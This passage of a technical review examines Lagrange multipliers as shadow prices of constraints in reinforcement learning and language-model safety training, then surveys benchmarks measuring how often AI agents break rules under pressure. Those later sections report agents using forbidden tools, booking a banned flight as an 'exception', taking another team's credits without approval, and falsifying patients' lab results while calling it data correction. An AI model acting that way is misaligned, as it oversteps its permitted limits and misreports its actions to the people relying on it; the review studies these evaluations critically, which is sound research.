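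The added constant does not affect the ratio between multipliers, because the ratio uses only slopes. The ratio measures how fast the pressure falls as the limit loosens, but not how strong the pressure is. The constant also does not affect the share of the range lost, because it cancels in both the loss and the range. For the delivery robot, the bottom of the range is the value of standing still. Another task needs a comparable reference point, such as a safe fallback policy, and a developer who picks a worse fallback makes the loss look smaller. Both measures require results at more than one limit.

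### A setting that hides the price

Because changes of scale make controllers hard to tune, Stooke and colleagues proposed rescaling the cost gradient during training. Spoor and colleagues used this setting in all their runs. The program updates the policy in the direction

(1 − u)∇J_R − u·b·∇J_C,

where u = λ/(1 + λ) and b = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖. The scaling factor b is the ratio of the lengths of the two gradients, so the reward and the cost have equal influence when λ is 1. The consequences for the logged multiplier follow in four steps:

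1. Since u/(1 − u) = λ, dividing the direction by 1 − u gives ∇J_R − λb∇J_C. The fee that the policy faces, in the original units, is therefore λb.
2. At a stationary point this direction is zero, so ∇J_R = λb∇J_C, and λb is the shadow price.
3. Taking lengths on both sides gives ‖∇J_R‖ = λb‖∇J_C‖. By the definition of b, the right-hand side equals λ‖∇J_R‖.
4. If the reward gradient is not zero, λ must be 1.

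For the delivery robot, b falls from 4 to 2 when the limit rises from 3 to 4, but λ stays at 1. If the limit has slack, dual ascent takes λ to zero. From an exact, noise-free log, a reader could therefore tell whether a limit binds but not how strongly. Stooke and colleagues count it as an advantage that the rescaling encourages a multiplier of 1, because this gives developers an obvious starting value.

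The same argument applies to the 25 fixed multipliers. With exact gradients, training with a multiplier other than 1 has no resting point where the reward and the cost pull in opposite directions. Real runs with different multipliers ended at different costs, but the multipliers, which ranged from 0.1 to 10, are not the slopes of the frontier. Those slopes have to be calculated from the returns and costs.

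Real gradients are noisy, and the noise restores some information about the pressure. Suppose the delivery robot's program estimates the reward gradient with a typical error of 10 and the cost gradient with one of 5. At a limit of 3, the measured lengths are about √(4² + 10²) = 10.8 and √(1² + 5²) = 5.1, so b is about 2.1 and λ settles near 4/2.1 = 1.9. At a limit of 4, b is about 2.0 and λ settles near 1.0. The multiplier roughly follows the pressure, but its level depends on the noise. If larger batches of experience cut both errors to a tenth, λ at a limit of 3 would fall to about 1.1 with no change in the pressure.

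Spoor and colleagues also smooth b by averaging it over recent updates. While the policy is changing, b lags behind and λ can move away from 1. Once the policy stops changing, the average catches up and λ settles at the same value as it would without smoothing. The practical remedy is to log both b and λ and average their product over the last part of the run.

### Dual methods for language models

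Language models offer a more direct way to find the multiplier. Developers usually train them to maximise a learned reward minus a penalty of w per nat of divergence from the starting model. With a fee of λ on a learned measure of harm, the best model has an exact formula. It gives response y with probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp((r(y) − λc(y)) / w),

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and c is the harm score. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, used this to compute the multiplier before any training. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the starting model, scored them, and reweighted the scores to find the λ at which the average would just meet the limit. They then trained the model once, with that λ fixed.

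Suppose the starting model gives two responses to a request equally often. The detailed response has a reward of 2 and a harm score of 1, and the cautious one has a reward of 1 and a harm score of 0. If w is 1, the best model without a limit gives the detailed response 73 percent of the time. An average harm limit of 0.5 has a multiplier of 1, and a limit of 0.3 has a multiplier of 1.85. Lost reward accounts for 1 in both multipliers, because the detailed response has one extra unit of reward per extra unit of harm. The other 0.85 at the tighter limit comes from the divergence penalty, since giving the detailed response less than half the time moves the model away from its starting point. The shadow price of a limit on a language model can therefore include the penalty for moving away from the starting model, as well as lost reward.

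Huang and colleagues computed multipliers for eight safety targets. The trained models' safety scores were close to the predictions, and larger multipliers made the models safer but less helpful. But the calculation assumes the model can represent any distribution of responses. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that the ideal multiplier and the one for a real network can differ by an amount that grows with the square root of the network's representation error.

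Their own method, Constrained Alignment via Iterative Dualization, starts from the one-shot multiplier λ. After each round of training, it measures the new model's safety on fresh responses and adjusts λ for the next round. Across seven safety targets, the one-shot method tended to fall short of the lower ones and overshoot the higher ones, while the iterative method stayed closer to all of them.

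Zhang and colleagues also trained models with targets for both harmlessness and humour, and their results give secant prices measured in helpfulness alone. Raising both targets from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced the gain in helpfulness from 1.11 to 0.78, a price of 1.1 per unit. Raising both from 0.5 to 1.0 reduced the gain to −0.02, a price of 1.6 per unit, so the price rose as the limits tightened. With harmlessness held at 0.3, raising the humour target from 0.3 to 1.2 reduced the gain by 0.15, a price of about 0.17 per unit. The price of humour looks low, but a different model scores each quality, so one unit of humour may not be comparable to one unit of harmlessness.

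Other developers keep the simultaneous updates and try to stabilise them. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the updates of both the model and the multiplier to damp their oscillations, so that the model from the final update is usable. Pandit and colleagues' language-model method uses a fixed penalty, which avoids oscillation altogether but leaves no learned multiplier to read.

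### Multipliers without retraining

Developers can also apply a limit to a model without changing its weights. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes LARA, a method that finds one multiplier from a small set of calibration prompts. Under the formula above, average harm never rises as λ rises, so repeatedly halving the range of possible values locates the λ that just meets the limit. The search covers a bounded range because an unbounded one might have no finite solution. The model then generates several responses to each user's request, and the program returns the one with the highest r − λc.

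Chittepu and colleagues call the result a shadow price for harmfulness, and it was 0.6 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. They trained both scoring models on pairwise comparisons, so a difference of one unit corresponds roughly to odds of 2.7 to 1 that an annotator would pick one response over the other. At the limit, one unit of harmfulness is worth 0.6 units of helpfulness, including any penalty for moving away from the starting model. Comparisons determine only differences between scores, so elasticity and the simple share of value lost have no meaning here.

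In tests, the model exceeded the harm limit when λ was below its calibrated value and lost helpfulness unnecessarily when λ was above it. λ is exactly a shadow price only for methods that choose between whole responses. For methods that steer each word as the model writes it, λ is a heuristic.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the chosen responses hardly changed between multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models used in the main evaluation. That is plausible, but a learned harm score that no longer tracked real harm could produce the same result. In either case, the multiplier of 0.6 is a property of the two scoring models, the starting model and the selection rule. The language model was never trained under this limit, so the figure is not evidence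 that the model has any motive to exceed it.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) applies dual ascent during deployment. The agent's weights are fixed, and it adapts to a new task from its recent history. A separate part of the network predicts the cost of each action, and the program makes costly actions less likely by multiplying each action's probability by exp(−λ × predicted cost) and rescaling. After each episode, λ rises if the agent exceeded its cost budget and falls if it stayed under it. On average, this lowered costs in all five test environments and final returns in four.

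This multiplier starts at zero in every deployment and cannot exceed a preset maximum, so early readings mostly reflect how many episodes have passed and how far they went over budget. Its units also differ, because the reweighting balances predicted cost against divergence from the original policy, without using reward. Even a settled value would therefore measure how far the agent has to diverge from that policy per unit of predicted cost saved, rather than how much reward it gives up.

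## Whether learned multipliers predict what a constraint costs

A multiplier is a useful measure of pressure on a limit only if it predicts what happens when that limit changes. When training uses a single limit on an average, a developer can test the prediction by retraining with a slightly different limit, but each new run gives only one comparison. Some newer training methods set a separate limit for every data point, or for every situation a robot can be in. A single run of these methods produces thousands of multipliers, and researchers have begun to test their predictions.

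### A limit for every data point

A loss measures how bad a model's output is. Most training minimises the average loss, which can hide poor results for a small group of users or in a rare emergency. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) instead requires a loss to stay below a threshold on practically every input. Each data point z then has its own multiplier, λ(z). If the limits loosen by small amounts u(z), the lowest achievable average loss falls by roughly the average of λ(z)u(z) over the data.

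The multiplier is therefore the reduction in the best average loss per unit of loosening, divided by the share of the data affected. For example, when loosening the limits for a group of inputs lowers that loss by 0.02 per unit, the group's multiplier is 0.2 if the group makes up a tenth of the data and 20 if it makes up a thousandth.

Large multipliers on rare inputs make training unreliable, because the training data may contain few such inputs or none. *Everywhere Learning* therefore caps every multiplier at some value Γ. Like the price caps on the Texas power grid, the cap lets the model exceed any limit for a penalty of Γ per unit. A multiplier at the cap therefore shows only that the pressure is at least Γ.

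### Using multipliers to decide which limits to relax

Resilient constrained learning, which Hounie and colleagues proposed in 2023, also lets a model exceed its limits, but at a price that rises with the excess. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) applies it to forecasts, with a separate limit on the error at each future time step. Training chooses the model and the relaxations ζ together, to minimise

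average loss + h(ζ), subject to lossᵢ ≤ εᵢ + ζᵢ for every step i.

Here εᵢ is the original limit and h is the penalty the developer assigns to relaxing the limits. The best relaxation makes the marginal penalty for each limit equal to that limit's multiplier. If h is βζ²/2 for each limit, then ζ = λ/β. Every binding limit then loosens in proportion to its multiplier, whereas a fixed penalty per unit of relaxation loosens only the limits whose multipliers reach the cap.

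Suppose this rule sets the delivery robot's speed limit, and the owner counts a cost of u² dollars a trip for raising the limit from 3 to 3 + u. For the robot that earns 10x − x², the best relaxation is 1, which raises the limit to 4. For the calm robot, which earns 7.5x − x², it is only 0.375. The rule loosens the limit more for the robot that gains more from extra speed. This makes sense for forecasts, where the multiplier measures accuracy that users want. It is dangerous if the objective is a poor proxy, unless h includes the harm that a looser limit would do.

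### A network that outputs multipliers

The usual way to train with pointwise limits is to store one multiplier for each training example, which gives no multiplier for a new example. Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Samples Importance*, train a second neural network that takes an example as input and outputs its multiplier. Their training program repeats three steps:

1. It trains the main model on its objective plus the constraint losses, weighted by the current multipliers, with an added squared penalty on violations.
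2. For each training example, it calculates a target by adding a multiple of the current violation to the current multiplier and keeping the result between 0 and Γ.
3. It trains the multiplier network to match these targets.

The second step runs dual ascent separately for each example. The third step fits a single function to the results, and that function can then be applied to examples the multiplier network was not trained on.

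Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro also prove that these multipliers bound the effect of moving the limits. Let P(u) be the lowest attainable objective after the limits loosen by u(z), and let λ̂(z) be the network's multiplier. With high probability,

P(u) ≥ P(0) − E[λ̂(z)u(z)] − ε.

This is the earlier cap on the gain from a looser limit, written for a minimisation problem and with an error ε. Four sources contribute to the error:

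- **Duality gap.** The main network cannot represent every mixture of models. The bound on this term grows if even the safest model has little slack.
- **Approximation.** The multiplier network may be unable to represent the true multipliers.
- **Sampling.** The program estimates the losses from a finite sample. A higher cap Γ makes errors in the constraint loss matter more.
- **Generalisation.** The average multiplier on new data may differ from the average on the training data. A more complex multiplier network tends to increase this error while reducing the approximation error.

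If u is negative, the theorem gives a minimum increase in the optimal objective from tightening the limits. But ε does not shrink when the change is small. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the average multiplier is 2. Tightening every limit by 0.1 must then raise the optimal objective by at least 0.15, but for a tightening of 0.01 the bound is below zero, which makes it useless. The theorem also concerns an average over the data, so it does not guarantee that any single example's multiplier is accurate. Its proof assumes that the losses are convex in the model's outputs and that training finds the exact optimum, which real training only approximates.

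### Finding the binding limits and ranking them

Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro tested the method on four tasks:

- **Digits.** A network classifies 60,000 images of handwritten digits. For each image, the score of the correct digit must beat each of the nine others by a margin. The objective is to keep the network's weights small.
- **Power grid.** A network sets generation and voltages on a 30-node test grid for 8,000 patterns of demand. It minimises the cost of generation within the grid's physical limits.
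- **Workflows.** A network predicts whether a team of language models will solve a coding task. Its loss must stay below 0.1 on each of 24,489 cases, and its objective is to rank successful teams above unsuccessful ones.
- **Unlearning.** A language model with about a billion parameters must forget 400 question-and-answer pairs about 20 fictitious authors, with four limits on each pair. The objective is to preserve its behaviour on other text.

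They compared the network's multipliers on unseen examples with reference multipliers from a separate run that stored a multiplier for each example. The table gives three scores. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen binding limit gets a higher multiplier than a randomly chosen non-binding one, so random guessing would give 0.5. Rank correlation compares the full order of the two sets of multipliers, on a scale from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reverse order). NDCG, a measure from search-engine research, gives most weight to the top of the list and has a maximum of 1.

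| Task | Share of limits that bind | AUC | NDCG | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.5% | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Power grid | 5.1% | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Workflows | 54% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| Unlearning | 80% | 0.71 | 0.39 | −0.05 |

The network was much better at finding which limits bind than at ranking them by how hard they bind. On the first three tasks, it also placed many of the largest multipliers near the top of its ranking. On unlearning, the task closest to safety training for a language model, it identified binding limits only moderately well, and its ranking was no better than chance.

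Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro attribute the low rank correlations to the many multipliers close to zero, whose order is mostly noise. This is plausible for the digits and the power grid, but not for the workflows, where more than half of the limits bind. With an AUC of 0.94, the rank correlation over all the workflow limits should be about 0.65, even if the order within the binding and non-binding groups were random. The reported 0.21 may therefore cover only some of the limits, such as the binding ones.

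The "unseen" examples are also withheld only from the multiplier network. The evaluation procedure described in the paper still uses them to train the main model. In three of the tasks, the multiplier network takes the main model's internal representation of an example as input, so some information about the withheld limits could reach it that way.

### Adding limits and measuring the cost

Agreement with a second training run shows that the multipliers are reproducible, but not that they predict how much a limit raises the objective. Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro tested this directly on the digits. They formed sets of withheld examples with different average multipliers, imposed the limits for each set and solved the problem again. The higher a set's average multiplier, the more the objective rose, while randomly chosen sets all raised it by about the same amount. The same test on the workflows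 showed a similar but weaker trend. The individual multipliers for the digits also make sense, since a clear zero had small multipliers for every wrong digit, while a seven that looked like a one had a large multiplier for the limit that separates those two digits.

These results concern the order of the costs, not their exact size. Imposing a limit is also a larger change than moving it slightly. For the delivery robot with earnings of 10x − x², imposing a limit with multiplier λ costs a total of λ²/4 dollars a trip, so doubling the multiplier quadruples the cost. A multiplier can therefore rank limits correctly by total cost without being proportional to it.

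A multiplier from a run that still breaks its limits may not have reached the shadow price, which also complicates the power grid results. The model's average generation cost was 3.63 percent below the reference optimum, which presumably required breaking some limits. Its average violation was 2.70 percent of the permitted range, compared with 0.49 percent for one of the methods that store a multiplier for each example.

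None of the four tasks involves an agent that could try to loosen its limits. In the digit task, the multipliers show how much larger a network's weights must be to classify a difficult image correctly. Even the power grid's limits, which protect real equipment, apply here to a predictor's outputs. The experiments support using multipliers to find demanding requirements in training data, but they do not test whether a multiplier measures how strongly an agent presses against a safety limit.

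### Multipliers for a robot's situation

Robot control comes closer to that question. A limit on average cost allows a robot to be dangerous in some starting situations if it is safe enough in others. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, instead set a limit for each starting state, meaning a full description of the situation, such as the robot's position and speed. A network outputs a multiplier for each state, which they interpret as follows:

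| Multiplier | Interpretation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Safe, with room to spare | The expected cost is below the limit. |
| Positive and finite | On the boundary of the safe region | The expected cost equals the limit. |
| Very large | No safe course of action left | Every policy exceeds the limit, so the multiplier rises at every update. |

One of their examples is a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At v metres per second it needs v²/10 metres to stop, so at 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres. At that speed, the multiplier should be zero if an obstacle is 60 metres ahead and finite if it is 40 metres ahead. At 30 metres a collision is unavoidable, and the multiplier should grow without bound.

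A trained network cannot output infinity, so Ma and colleagues treated any multiplier above 2 as infinite. The interpretation depends on this threshold, which they chose based on the scale of the estimated rewards and costs. Multipliers scale with the rewards, so multiplying every reward by 10 could raise the multipliers at boundary states above 2, even though the robot would have just as many safe options as before.

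The three categories also discard the information needed to measure pressure. If two cars are on the same boundary and one has a stronger incentive to arrive early, its multiplier should be higher, but both belong in the middle row. A very large multiplier can arise even if the objective hardly favours crossing the limit, because it only means that the robot can no longer comply.

In two simulated tasks with obstacles, the method made robots safer. An episode counted as dangerous if more than 10 percent of the robot's actions were unsafe. Ma and colleagues' robots had 3 and 8 dangerous episodes in 100 tests, compared with 47 to 77 for robots trained with three methods that limit only the average. Ma and colleagues' robots also earned less reward than the others.

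### Why the multiplier networks were unstable

Ma and colleagues trained the multiplier network by dual ascent and acknowledged that it oscillated. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the problem to the usual lag between a violation and the multiplier's response. They argue that using a network makes the oscillation worse, because raising the multiplier for a dangerous state also raises it for similar safe states, and because the network can lose the multipliers it learned for dangerous states that the robot no longer visits after the policy changes.

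Dual ascent also works differently on a network's parameters than on separate multipliers. Suppose a network outputs λ(x) = wx, where w is its only parameter. If a violation at x = 1 raises w by a, the multiplier at x = 1 rises by a, but the multiplier at x = 3 rises by 3a, even if there was no violation at x = 3.

Zhang and colleagues added a squared penalty on violations and trained the network to match a calculated target for each state, the same combination that Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro use. In eight simulated tasks, their method balanced reward and safety better than the alternatives and oscillated less than the older multiplier network. When they went back to dual ascent on the parameters but kept the squared penalty, the oscillations increased. They also proved that the multipliers converge if the network can represent any function, the return is concave in the policy and the cost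 is convex in it. Reinforcement learning problems generally do not meet the last two conditions.

### Checking the multipliers against known safe regions

Ma and colleagues calculated the true safe region for the braking car and used it to show that a limit on the average represents that region poorly. For the two obstacle tasks, where no simple formula gives the safe region, they illustrated their multipliers with one selected episode each. In one episode, the multiplier exceeded 2 while moving blocks obstructed the robot. The robot turned and waited, and the multiplier fell once the blocks had moved away. This is the expected pattern, but we can't tell from two selected episodes how often the multipliers are wrong.

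*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) adopted the same three categories for simulated motorway driving. In light traffic, 21.5 percent of episodes ended in a collision or with the car leaving the road when the learned policy was combined with a conventional planner, compared with 30.8 percent for the policy alone and 62.5 percent for the planner alone. These figures do not measure the accuracy of the multipliers.

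Zhang and colleagues call their multipliers "well-calibrated", but their evidence is a set of heat maps that they inspected by eye. In a task with obstacles, the multipliers around each obstacle rose with the robot's speed, as they should, because a faster robot needs more room to brake. The older type of network, based on Ma and colleagues' method, gave high multipliers almost everywhere at high speed.

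Inside the obstacles, the new network's multipliers fell as speed rose. Zhang and colleagues explain that a faster robot leaves the obstacle sooner. But by their definition of cost, a robot inside an obstacle has already exceeded the limit, so no action can make that state safe at any speed. Under the three categories, its multiplier should always be very large. The learned value seems instead to depend on how long the violation will last. That value is useful information about danger, but it is not a shadow price or a reliable sign that the robot has no safe option left.

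Researchers could run a stricter test with the braking car by comparing the multiplier with the v²/10 rule at every speed and distance, and counting both missed unavoidable collisions and false alarms. They could then retrain the car with a larger reward for arriving early. The finite multipliers should rise, but the boundary between finite and very large multipliers should stay in the same place, because the reward does not affect the car's stopping distance.

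## Estimating the pressure in language-model agents

Nobody can look up the multiplier of a limit on a deployed language model. The developer may have used multipliers in training, but companies then turn the model into an agent that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, and they add their own limits. Those limits were not part of training, so researchers have to infer the pressure from what the agent does.

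An agent's violation rate, or how often it breaks a limit, is the easiest quantity to measure. The rate depends on both the gain from crossing the limit, which the shadow price measures, and the agent's resistance, which is the largest gain per unit of violation that it will pass up. A low rate may mean that crossing would gain the agent little, or that the agent resists a large gain.

### A simple model of violations

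Suppose a company tells a coding agent to use at most ten hours of computing time on a task, but does not enforce the limit. An eleventh hour would add λ points to the agent's score, and the agent's resistance is ρ points per hour. A simple model gives the chance that the agent takes the extra hour as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(λ − ρ)/τ)).

Here τ, also in points, measures how erratic the agent's choices are. If the gain equals the resistance, the agent crosses the limit half the time. When τ is very small, the agent almost always crosses if the gain is larger and almost never if the resistance is larger.

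The table compares two agents, both with τ = 1.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from an eleventh hour, λ | 2 points | 8 points |
| Resistance, ρ | 4 points | 10 points |
| Violation rate | 12% | 12% |
| Violation rate if every point is worth twice as much | 50% | 99.8% |
| Violation rate if a reminder adds 2 points to resistance | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Most it would pay for permission to use the hour | 2 points | 8 points |

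The two agents have the same violation rate, and a reminder of the rule affects them equally. But agent B faces four times as much pressure, and it breaks the limit almost every time once the stakes double. A third agent with a gain of 2, a resistance of 6 and a τ of 2 would also have a rate of 12 percent, so the rate alone cannot determine all three values.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, use the same kind of curve for an agent that weighs its task against a rule of conduct. They call the stakes at which the chance of a violation passes 50 percent the agent's "price". Unlike a shadow price, this figure measures the agent's resistance to breaking the rule. It would be 4 points for agent A and 10 for agent B. They prove that an agent that follows such a curve will break any rule if the task becomes valuable enough, provided it responds to the task's value at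 all. Their model also includes an agent that learns how often people reward each action in each situation and ignores the stakes. Raising the gain would not change that agent's violation rate, so researchers need to check that the curve fits before they use it.

### When no permitted plan exists

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) studied agents whose rules get in the way of their tasks. They adapted three established tests, TravelPlanner (planning trips), WebArena (using websites) and ToolBench (calling software tools), and added a medical scenario. They trace pressure to scarce time or money, to obstacles such as tools that keep failing, and to people who stress urgency or offer a forbidden shortcut. In a preliminary study with TravelPlanner, compliance fell when runs lasted more than fifty steps or tools sometimes returned errors, even though nobody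 had urged the agent to hurry.

The main experiment paired strict rules with requests that conflicted with them. In one case, an agent had to get a user to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without air travel. It searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and booked a flight as an "exception". When the request contained no urgent language, the agent met the same obstacle but replied that no permitted route existed.

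Jiang and Tang report the average share of applicable constraints that an agent satisfied at each step, not the share of runs with a violation. They count a task as completed even if the agent broke a rule to do it. They also count a well-explained refusal as completion when the task is impossible.

| Model | Constraints satisfied, low pressure | Constraints satisfied, high pressure | Relative fall | Tasks completed, low and high pressure |
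|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 24% | 13.1%, 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 28% | 12.2%, 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 8% | 48.1%, 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 32% | 66.3%, 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 23% | 60.9%, 69.0% |

Jiang and Tang conclude that agents give up safety to succeed. GPT-4o fits this description, since it completed more tasks as its compliance fell. But Gemini and both Qwen models did worse on both measures, which suggests that the harder conditions also made them less competent.

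They also conclude that reasoning ability speeds up the decline in compliance. GPT-4o rated how elaborately each agent justified breaking rules, on a scale from 0 to 5, and the scores rose from 1.6 for Qwen3-8B to 4.6 for GPT-4o. This supports the claim that more capable models write better excuses, although GPT-4o was rating its own justifications too. The evidence for a faster decline is weaker. GPT-4o's compliance fell by about the same proportion as the smallest model's, and the two most capable models satisfied more constraints under high pressure than the other three did under low pressure. Asking an agent to criticise its own plan first made the fall slightly larger for GPT-4o and slightly smaller for Qwen3-32B.

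The proposed remedy, pressure isolation, keeps urgent messages and repeated failures away from the part of the system that makes the plan. It reduced the fall in compliance from 22.4 to 12.5 percentage points for Gemini and from 16.6 to 14.6 for GPT-4o. For Qwen3-32B the fall shrank from 13.0 to 4.7 points, but mostly because the model complied less under low pressure. Hiding the urgency could work by preserving the planner's resistance or by making the task seem less valuable, and the experiment does not show which.

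The Tokyo trip has no finite shadow price. If arriving on time is a requirement, no plan can satisfy the ban on flying, so V does not exist. If a refusal counts as a permitted outcome, lifting the ban is worth one task, but the ban cannot be loosened slightly, so V still has no slope. In both cases the researchers decided in advance what a violation would achieve. Differences between models on such tasks therefore reflect both their resistance and how well they understood the problem.

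### Benchmarks that raise the incentive

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of resistance, with 5,874 tasks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-replication. The agent has a safe tool and a forbidden one, and is told that both would complete the task but that the forbidden one would do harm. The safe tool always returns an error. The agent then receives up to 12 increasingly intense messages about, for example, a deadline, financial losses or its own replacement. The run ends if the agent uses the forbidden tool.

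Across 12 models, the average violation rate was 18.6 percent before any pressure and 46.9 percent by the last message. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest final rate, 10.5 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 79.0 percent. These rates count every run in which the agent had given in by that point, so they would rise even if the later messages were no more persuasive than the first. A constant 3.5 percent chance of giving in at each message would produce the same increase.

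Putting all the messages in one conversation may also exaggerate their effect. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) measured how strongly seven models preferred immediate rewards to later ones. A sentence about pressure raised their discount rate 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation and 12.6-fold when it followed earlier answers. The paper attributes the difference to models treating a repeated question as a request to answer differently.

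Sehwag and colleagues measure "resilience" as the average pressure level at which a model uses the forbidden tool. This comes close to measuring resistance, but it leaves out the runs in which the model never used the tool. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore scores lower than Gemini 2.0 Flash (1.8 versus 2.3), although Claude used the forbidden tool in 12.2 percent of tasks and Gemini in 77.8 percent. A better estimate would include the runs without a violation and treat their thresholds as above the highest pressure level tested.

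One of their comparisons does isolate resistance. When the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept its function and warning the same, the average rate rose from 46.9 to 64.2 percent, and o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent. The gain from using the tool was the same under both names, so the new name must have lowered the models' resistance.

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) instead varied the wording of the goal. Each of their 40 scenarios has one version that demands the result and another that only mentions its benefits. In one scenario, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial. The target is 50 patients, but only 30 are eligible, and the agent can edit the medical records. One model changed the laboratory results of 25 ineligible patients and said it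 was correcting data errors.

In the current version of the benchmark, violation rates range from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20. Agents broke the rules in 34 percent of the paired runs when the prompt demanded the result and in 29 percent when it only mentioned the benefits. The setting made a much larger difference. Agents that checked experimental data for a journal submission manipulated it in 66.7 percent of runs, while agents doing nearly the same work for a grant renewal did so in 4.5 percent. The agents may have resisted fraud more strongly in a grant application or expected to gain less from it, but the violation rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

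In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) directly varied how much an agent gains by taking a shortcut. Each of their seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut. For example, an agent that has to keep a cloud service within its budget can take credits from another team without approval. Ten models used the shortcuts in 5.1 percent of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases.

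With the official procedure available, agents completed 98.9 percent of the tasks, so taking the forbidden shortcut could hardly improve their results. When the researchers blocked the procedure, the shortcut rate rose from 1.9 to 17.6 percent. When they permitted the shortcut but made it useless, agents took it 7.6 percentage points less often than when it was both permitted and useful. The agents thus responded to what the shortcut would achieve, but describing the task as critical had no effect on the rate.

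Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, held the gain from breaking a rule fixed and varied the penalty. A purchasing agent had to buy printer toner under a rule that required a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged 5,200 dollars and the cheapest uncertified one charged 2,800, so a violation always saved 2,400 dollars. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, 10 of the 12 models always complied.

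The researchers then told the models that violators faced a fine of 2,400 dollars but would probably escape notice. A fine makes a violation less profitable, so the choice model predicts fewer violations if resistance stays the same. Five models still complied every time, but Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent. It returned to 100 percent when the fine was large and likely. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, but a fall of 66 points is far larger than the sampling error. Naming a small fine apparently turned the prohibition into a cost, which lowered Gemini's resistance by more than the fine lowered the gain from a violation.

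In another condition, with neutral wording and the small fine, an urgent deadline reduced compliance to 9 percent or less in all 12 models. Okamoto and colleagues describe urgency as a universal weakness, but the deadline also made breaking the rule more useful, because certified suppliers took at least a week to deliver and uncertified ones took two or three days.

### Changing the limit

To estimate the shadow price, an experiment has to measure the gain separately from the agent's resistance. No published study appears to have done this fully for a language-model agent, but three designs could.

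The most direct method is to make the limit impossible for the agent to cross and measure task success at several settings of the limit. Resistance then does not affect the measurement. If the coding agent succeeds on 60 percent of tasks with a ten-hour limit and 64 percent with a twelve-hour limit, the shadow price is about 2 percentage points per hour. Measuring such small differences precisely takes many runs. With 100 runs at each limit, the standard error of the 4-point difference would be about 7 points, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,200 runs at each limit.

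*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) contains the nearest published case. Its agents had a budget of 5 million tokens, the units in which language models process text, and a program stopped any agent that used them up. When the researchers reran agents without this cutoff, some produced much better solutions, while others still did poorly. But the study removed the limit instead of testing it at several levels, and the limit was for controlling costs rather than for safety.

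The design assumes that the agent pursues the same goal at every limit and knows how to use its resources. One agent in the study thought its workload had 49 items when it had millions, and it stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens unused. A larger budget would not have helped it, so its measured shadow price would be zero however much it wanted to succeed. The shadow price also measures what a looser limit adds to the researchers' score, which may not be what the agent values. The design does not work for rules that researchers cannot tighten or loosen by degrees, such as a ban on falsifying records.

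### Selling an extension

A second design measures how many points the agent would give up for an extra hour. The company offers the coding agent an eleventh hour in exchange for p points off its final score, and varies p between runs. Accepting the offer breaks no rule, so p replaces ρ in the choice model. When p is 5, agent A would accept in 5 percent of runs and agent B in 95 percent. The value of p at which an agent accepts half the time is an estimate of λ, and the steepness of the acceptance curve around that value gives τ.

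*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) defines the payment a model requires for an inconvenience as this midpoint. For a painful stimulus at half the tolerable level, four models began to accept at 1 to 5 euros and GPT-4o at almost 150. Mixtral refused every amount, so it had no midpoint. These choices were hypothetical and did not concern a limit on the model's own work. Some agents in *Instrumental Choices* could request an extension, but the extension had no stated price.

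The agent must believe the offer. If agent B is certain of the charge but thinks the hour has only a 50 percent chance of arriving, it will give up at most 4 points instead of 8. If it doubts that anyone will deduct the points, it may accept the offer however large the charge. Announcing a charge may not be enough to affect the agent's choice. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that incentives built into the payoffs of a bargaining game and a committee vote changed agents' behaviour, but that incentives merely stated in the prompt had no effect in the four tasks that tested them. A better offer might charge the agent something it needs for the task, such as memory.

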